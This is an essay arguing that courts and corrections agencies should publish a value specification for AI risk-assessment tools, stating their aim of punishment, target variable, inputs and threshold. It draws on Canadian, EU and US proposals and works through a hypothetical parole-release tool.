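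But a score can also hide a judge's reasons. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 bail judges in four large American courts and found that they invoked scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions that eased pressures such as heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A judge who wants to detain someone because the alleged crime is repellent can cite the score if it is high and omit it otherwise. Risk would then appear in the record as the reason for detention, even though the judge had acted on desert and cited risk because it was a more respectable reason.

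## What a specification for these tools should state

A value specification is a written statement of a tool's aims, limits and trade-offs. If a court publishes one for its risk score, it is easier to challenge a judge who cites the score to cover some other reason for detention. Tests of accuracy and fairness cannot replace the specification. Even if a parole tool predicted rearrest perfectly for every racial group, a board could still use it to hold a thief for years longer than the theft deserves, and an auditor who checked only the error rates would find nothing wrong.

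### What laws and proposals require about purpose

Canada has no law written for AI in its criminal courts. The Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes 29 recommendations for changing that in the province, and the Commission heard from more than 1,400 people before making them, according to CBA National's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026). *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (So, 2026) reports that agencies would have to disclose each of their AI systems, assess its impact and keep auditing it. A new statute would also set mandatory risk categories and subject AI systems to a precautionary principle.

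The Law Commission of Ontario's *Project Overview* gives the proposed framework three goals: promoting public safety, protecting legal rights and building public trust. These goals don't settle whether a parole board should release a high-risk thief who has already served all the time he deserves, because public safety favors keeping him in prison and legal rights may favor releasing him. The precautionary principle doesn't settle it either, because a board could refuse release as a precaution against a new crime or grant it as a precaution against unjust imprisonment.

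The commission has a good reason not to address the aim of punishment, because the federal parliament makes Canada's criminal law. The Criminal Code lists the objectives of sentencing and requires every sentence to be proportionate to the gravity of the offense and the offender's responsibility. But Ontario could require its own agencies to say which of those objectives a tool serves.

A task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, a US policy organization, published *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), a guide for agencies thinking of buying an AI system. Under the guide, an agency first defines the problem it wants to solve, explains how the tool would solve it better than the alternatives, and chooses a measure of success. It then screens out prohibited uses and rates the tool's risks and opportunities.

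These opening questions come closer to addressing a tool's purpose than most rules on AI do, but they don't cover which aim of punishment the tool serves. A prison department could name a specific problem, that too many people return within three years, and set a measurable goal of cutting the number by a tenth. It could reach that goal by treating people or by releasing fewer of those likely to return, and the two methods rest on different theories of punishment.

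The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) introduces three hypothetical cases to which the task force applied its guide in September. They concern AI-drafted police reports, public defenders' use of general-purpose AI, and the classification of state prisoners. The task force recognizes that the same technology can raise different questions depending on its purpose. But none of the cases is about bail, sentencing or parole, where a tool's purpose is most disputed.

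Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when objective facts already link that person to it. The act's preamble states that people should be "judged on their actual behaviour". A retributivist could agree, but the act derives this principle from the presumption of innocence, which no longer protects people from punishment for a crime once they have been convicted of it.

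Most AI tools for courts and prisons would instead fall into the act's high-risk category. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* places automated law enforcement systems there in principle. The category includes systems that assess the risk of reoffending using more than profiling alone, and systems that help judges interpret the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. The act may not cover some simple checklists, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

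The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the intended purpose and "what the system is designed to optimise for". That comes close to requiring them to state the target variable, but a provider could write "reconviction within two years, to support release decisions" without saying whether release should depend on desert, safety or reform. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so a court that plans to buy such a system needs to check which date is in force.

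The Council of Europe, a separate body with 46 member states, did choose rehabilitation as an aim. Scottish Legal News' *Council of Europe* reports that the body recommended that governments allow AI in prisons and probation only if it contributes to rehabilitating offenders. The recommendation does not bind governments, and its test is loose enough that Louisiana could argue that even its bar on parole passes, since low-risk prisoners must still complete courses.

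JUSTICE (2025), a British law reform charity, wants AI in the justice system to be "goal-led", with goals that include fair and lawful decisions. A court could pursue any of the usual aims of punishment fairly and lawfully, so this goal does not determine which one it should pursue.

### Separating the aims

Requiring officials to name an aim doesn't help them agree on one. In *Beyond “Fairness”*, the philosopher Tashmia Sabera (2025) proposes giving the two main families of theories separate areas of government. Sabera starts from a right to be treated as an individual. Following the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, Sabera holds that to respect this right, officials must treat a person's past choices as that person's own and recognize that the person can reflect on a bad disposition and control it.

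Sabera thinks negative retributivism respects this right best, so it should govern punishment and policing. Courts and police could not use any statistical predictions about individuals. Consequentialism would guide long-term social policy, such as reducing poverty, where governments could use algorithms to look for the causes of crime. When the two conflict, negative retributivism would have priority. Sabera holds to this even in extreme cases, and would not allow a court to confine someone on a forecast that he will incite genocide.

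The main objection is that negative retributivism does not support such a broad ban. It forbids punishing people more than they deserve, but not using a forecast to release them sooner. Sabera even notes that the theory leaves room for forward-looking reasons. If a burglary deserves up to fifteen months, a board that releases one burglar after six months and another after twelve has punished neither too much. The ban therefore has to rest on the right to be treated as an individual, but respecting that right may leave both burglars worse off, because a cautious board without forecasts might hold them for the full fifteen months.

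Sabera's reply to another objection is more useful for designing a tool. The objection is that if the state may detain dangerous people before trial, it may also punish them for being dangerous. Sabera answers that detention is justified only in rare cases of grave harm, and only when a person's own actions give grounds for suspicion. Membership in a group with a high crime rate is not enough. Sabera stretches the word "desert" by applying it to dangerous conduct, but a specification could use the distinction between what someone has done and what similar people tend to do to decide which inputs to permit.

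### Ranking the aims by statute

A legislature could also rank the aims. England's sentencing law lists five purposes, including punishment, public protection and rehabilitation, without putting any of them first. The Model Penal Code comes closer to a ranking, since it allows other aims to influence a sentence only within the range of proportionate sentences.

Ranking the aims is a problem because it sets their order but not how much each one counts. Suppose a statute ranks public safety above desert within the permitted range, and a board can release only one of two burglars. The man who planned the burglary has a 20 percent chance of reoffending. His partner, who took part under threat, has a 21 percent chance. The board must release the planner because of one percentage point, although his partner is much less to blame. Since two forecasts are rarely identical, an aim ranked below safety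 would almost never affect a decision.

Legislators could avoid this by giving safety priority only when the difference in risk exceeds a threshold, such as ten points, or by setting limits that no forecast can override. They would then have to agree on numbers, which may be harder than agreeing on an order of priority.

### Weighing the theories by their probability

Frej Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, proposes weighing the theories together instead of choosing one. The rule is to rate each option under every theory, weight each rating by the probability that the theory is true, and choose the option with the highest total. He imagines a judge who thinks some form of consequentialism is slightly more likely to be true than its rival. One sentence is a little better if consequentialism is true but morally horrendous if it is false. Thomsen thinks the judge should choose the other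 sentence, as a hedge.

In Thomsen's example, an automated system combines three theories. The first has a 45 percent chance of being true and recommends 30 days in prison. The second has a 30 percent chance and recommends 180 days, and the third has a 25 percent chance and recommends 135 days. The weighted average is

0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135 = 101.25 days.

Thomsen warns that the simple average makes assumptions many theories reject. Retributivists often think that a day too many is worse than a day too few, and that each extra day of error is worse than the one before. The average gives the best result when the badness of a wrong sentence rises with the square of the error, though Thomsen says the average assumes a straight-line rise. Under other assumptions, the same three theories lead to very different sentences.

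| How bad a wrong sentence is | Best sentence |
|---|---|
| Rises with the square of the error | 101 days |
| Rises in proportion to the error | 135 days |
| Rises in proportion, but a day too many is three times as bad as a day too few | 30 days |

The second and third results come from asking whether to add one more day. At 30 days, another day has a 45 percent chance of making the sentence too long and a 55 percent chance of correcting one that is too short. If both errors are equally bad, the day is worth adding, and so is each further day until 135 days, when the chance of going too far rises to 70 percent. If a day too many is three times as bad as a day too few, the expected harm of adding the first day outweighs the benefit (3 × 45 against 55), so the sentence stays at 30 days.

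The main objection to Thomsen's method is that nobody has the standing to supply these numbers. A court would need probabilities for the theories and a common scale for comparing the wrongs each theory condemns. Philosophers have not agreed on either, and a change in the scale can more than quadruple the sentence. A prisoner who asked why he was serving 101 days would learn that none of the theories recommends it. Thomsen acknowledges that the rule faces serious theoretical challenges and presents it as promising but unfinished.

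A specification can draw on each of these approaches without settling the dispute between them. Sabera's priority for negative retributivism sets an upper limit on punishment, and a statute can name the aim that applies below that limit. Thomsen's point that errors are not equally bad is a reason to require officials to state how much worse one mistake is than another.

### A one-page specification

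The specification below is a synthesis that none of the bodies discussed above has proposed as a whole. The last column shows how much of each item already exists in a law or proposal.

| Item | What the agency must write | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Legal aim | The aim of punishment that the tool serves, and the statute that authorizes it | Synthesis |
| Decision served | The one decision that the score may inform, and who makes it | Existing |
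| Target variable | The outcome the tool predicts, and how that outcome differs from the aim | Partly existing |
| Permitted inputs | Each fact the tool uses, and whether it may raise the score, lower it or both | Partly existing |
| Threshold and cost ratio | The cutoff, the comparison of errors behind it, and the official who chose it | Synthesis |
| Limits from desert | The least and the most punishment that the person deserves, and who decided this | Partly existing |
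| What the person can do | The steps that would change the result, and whether they are available | Synthesis |
| Barred uses | Decisions in which nobody may use the score | Existing |
| Evidence that would end use | Results that would oblige the agency to stop, and the date of the next check | Partly existing |

The EU's requirement to document a system's intended purpose covers the decision the tool serves. Its rule on what a system optimizes for only partly covers the target variable, because the provider doesn't have to explain how, for example, rearrest differs from crime. The EU act and the American task force both screen for prohibited uses. The task force also wants agencies to reassess their tools at least once a year and to secure the right to end a contract. The specification adds a requirement that agencies decide in advance which results would make them stop using a tool.

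The rule on inputs borrows from the philosopher Renée Jorgensen, who would allow predictions in criminal law only from facts that a person can deliberately control. Sabera objects that control is often an illusion, since someone who grows up in an area with a lot of crime is more likely to have friends with arrest records. That is a good reason to exclude friends' arrest records, but a weaker reason to exclude a recent assault on another prisoner. The synthesis also includes the direction in which each fact may count, because some facts, such as youth, can raise risk while reducing blame.

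The limits based on desert come from limiting retributivism. In *Why does the machine punish?*, a student paper on the design of these tools, de Lange points out that under this theory lawmakers judge desert in advance, rather than case by case. De Lange thinks this makes retributivism easier to combine with machine learning. It also makes the limits cruder, because a single range for all burglaries ignores whether a burglar acted under threat. The specification therefore lets an agency use limits that a court has set for each person.

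### An early release tool, filled in

In a hypothetical state, the corrections department wants a tool to advise a release panel about people serving sentences for burglary or theft. The tool's specification might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Legal aim | Preventing burglary, robbery and violence through confinement, within the limits of desert |
| Decision served | Whether the panel releases a person who has served the lower limit or holds that person for three more months and then decides again |
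| Target variable | Conviction for a burglary, robbery or violent crime committed within three months of release. Many such crimes never lead to a conviction, so the department multiplies the forecast by three. |
| Permitted inputs | Convictions in the past ten years and proven misconduct in the past year may raise the forecast. Age may only lower it. Courses may only lower it, and only if a randomized trial has shown that they reduce reoffending. |
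| Threshold and cost ratio | 20 percent. The corrections commissioner judged one such crime to be as bad as five three-month extensions. |
| Limits from desert | The sentencing court sets both limits for each person. |
| What the person can do | Complete a listed course, avoid misconduct, correct errors in the record and speak to the panel. The panel may not hold people for missing a course that had no place for them. |
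| Barred uses | Bail, sentence length, security level and refusing anyone a hearing |
| Evidence that would end use | A trial in which panels with the tool prevent no more of these crimes than panels without it, for the same total time in prison. The first check is after two years. |

The 20 percent comes from the threshold formula used at bail, with the harm of a crime set at five times the harm of an extension. This means the commissioner has decided that preventing one burglary, robbery or violent crime is worth fifteen months of confinement, spread over five people. Readers who find that too much or too little can see which judgment they disagree with and who is responsible for it.

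Suppose the burglar from the invented case has served six months, and the court set his limits at six and fifteen. His old score put his chance of rearrest within two years at 50 percent, but the panel is deciding only about the next three months. If rearrests came at a steady rate, a 50 percent chance over eight quarters would be about 8 percent in each. If half of those arrests led to a conviction for one of the listed crimes, the forecast would be 4 percent. The department multiplies that by three, and the resulting 12 percent is below the threshold, so the tool would recommend release.

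Changing either of two assumptions could reverse this result. If he is twice as likely to offend in the first three months as the steady rate implies, the figure becomes 24 percent and the tool would advise holding him. It would also advise holding him if the department had estimated that only one in six offenders is convicted and multiplied by six. His freedom may therefore depend more on a guess about unrecorded crime than on any theory of punishment. With most current tools, nobody has to make that guess publicly, because designers predict arrests and leave the reader to treat them as crimes.

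The rule that age may only lower the forecast also has a drawback, because it can understate young people's risk. If the tool treats everyone under 25 as if they were 25, a group of 19-year-olds might have a forecast of 18 percent when their real risk is 26 percent. If the panel releases 100 of them, about 26 will commit a listed crime within three months, instead of the 18 forecast. A state that accepts this has decided not to hold people longer for being young, and it should publish the difference so that potential victims know about it.

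A rule about which direction a factor can move a forecast works only if the threshold for release is fixed. If the panel had to release the safest half of the prisoners, a course that moved one man into that half would push someone else out of it. The courses would then count against prisoners who hadn't taken them, even if the specification prohibited this.

Retributivists will disagree most about the lower limit. Michael Moore could welcome it, but a negative retributivist would want it set at zero, because on that view desert alone is no reason to detain someone harmless. The form doesn't resolve this dispute, but a legislature that leaves the lower limit blank sides with the negative retributivist, and members who disagree can see that.

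When the department checks the tool after two years, it cannot observe what the people it held would have done if released. It could therefore let the panel release a random fifth of those just above the threshold and follow them. Everyone in this experiment would have served the lower limit, so releasing them would not punish them less than they deserve, and those the panel held would still leave by the upper limit.

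Some experts would reject the tool no matter how well the department fills in the form. The Center for Justice Innovation advises against using AI in decisions that could drastically change a person's life. It cites Sara Friedman of the Council of State Governments Justice Center, who argues that courts and prisons should not rely on AI when they take away someone's freedom. A ban would avoid a bad formula's mistakes, but the panel would still have to judge how dangerous the burglar is, using an unwritten threshold that might change from one hearing to the next.

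### Legislatures that are vague on purpose

A politician might object that legislatures leave the aims of punishment vague because they could not pass laws otherwise. One member votes for a burglary law because he thinks burglars deserve prison, and another because she thinks prison keeps them out of people's houses. The law would fail if the members had to settle which of them was right. Cass Sunstein has defended such compromises as "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The US Sentencing Commission relied on a similar idea when it declined to choose between just deserts and crime control.

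Vague laws work tolerably well when judges apply them, because judges can balance the aims again in each case and explain the result. A tool with a threshold removes that flexibility. If it recommends holding everyone whose estimated risk is above 20 percent, somebody has chosen one balance between safety and liberty for thousands of people. If the legislature doesn't choose it, a designer or an official will, often without noticing. The state can't avoid this choice by omitting a specification, which only identifies who made it.

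The two members can also approve the same nine entries for different reasons, without agreeing on a theory of punishment. Sunstein defends this kind of agreement, which he calls incompletely theorized. The member who cares about desert can support the early release tool because nobody serves more than fifteen months for that burglary, and the one who cares about safety can support it because the panel uses the months below that limit to prevent crime. If they cannot agree on the cost ratio, they can let the commissioner set it for two years, after which it lapses unless the legislature renews it.

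A better argument for vagueness is that openness could make punishment harsher. Thomsen thinks automated sentencing is defensible in principle but may be unwise in practice because of penal populism, the political use of uninformed demands for severity. Judges often soften harsh laws, and replacing them would remove that protection. An opponent could easily misrepresent a published cost ratio by telling voters that the commissioner would rather see five families robbed than keep one criminal in prison. This reverses the ratio, but a nervous commissioner might still raise it from five to fifty, which would lower the threshold to 2 percent and keep almost everyone in prison until the upper limit.

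In Pennsylvania, public hearings led the sentencing commission to weaken its tool, but in Louisiana, legislators stated openly that only low-risk prisoners could have parole, and the result was severe. An upper limit based on desert offers some protection, because even with a ratio of fifty the burglar would be released after fifteen months. But a specification cannot stop a legislature determined to be harsh from raising that limit too.

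For some decisions, legislators may not agree even on these nine entries. The state can then keep the tool out of those decisions and leave them to judges or panels, who must give reasons that the prisoner can appeal. That would preserve the vagueness the legislature wanted. If the state bought a tool anyway, the vendor's default threshold, which no legislator voted for, would settle the question.
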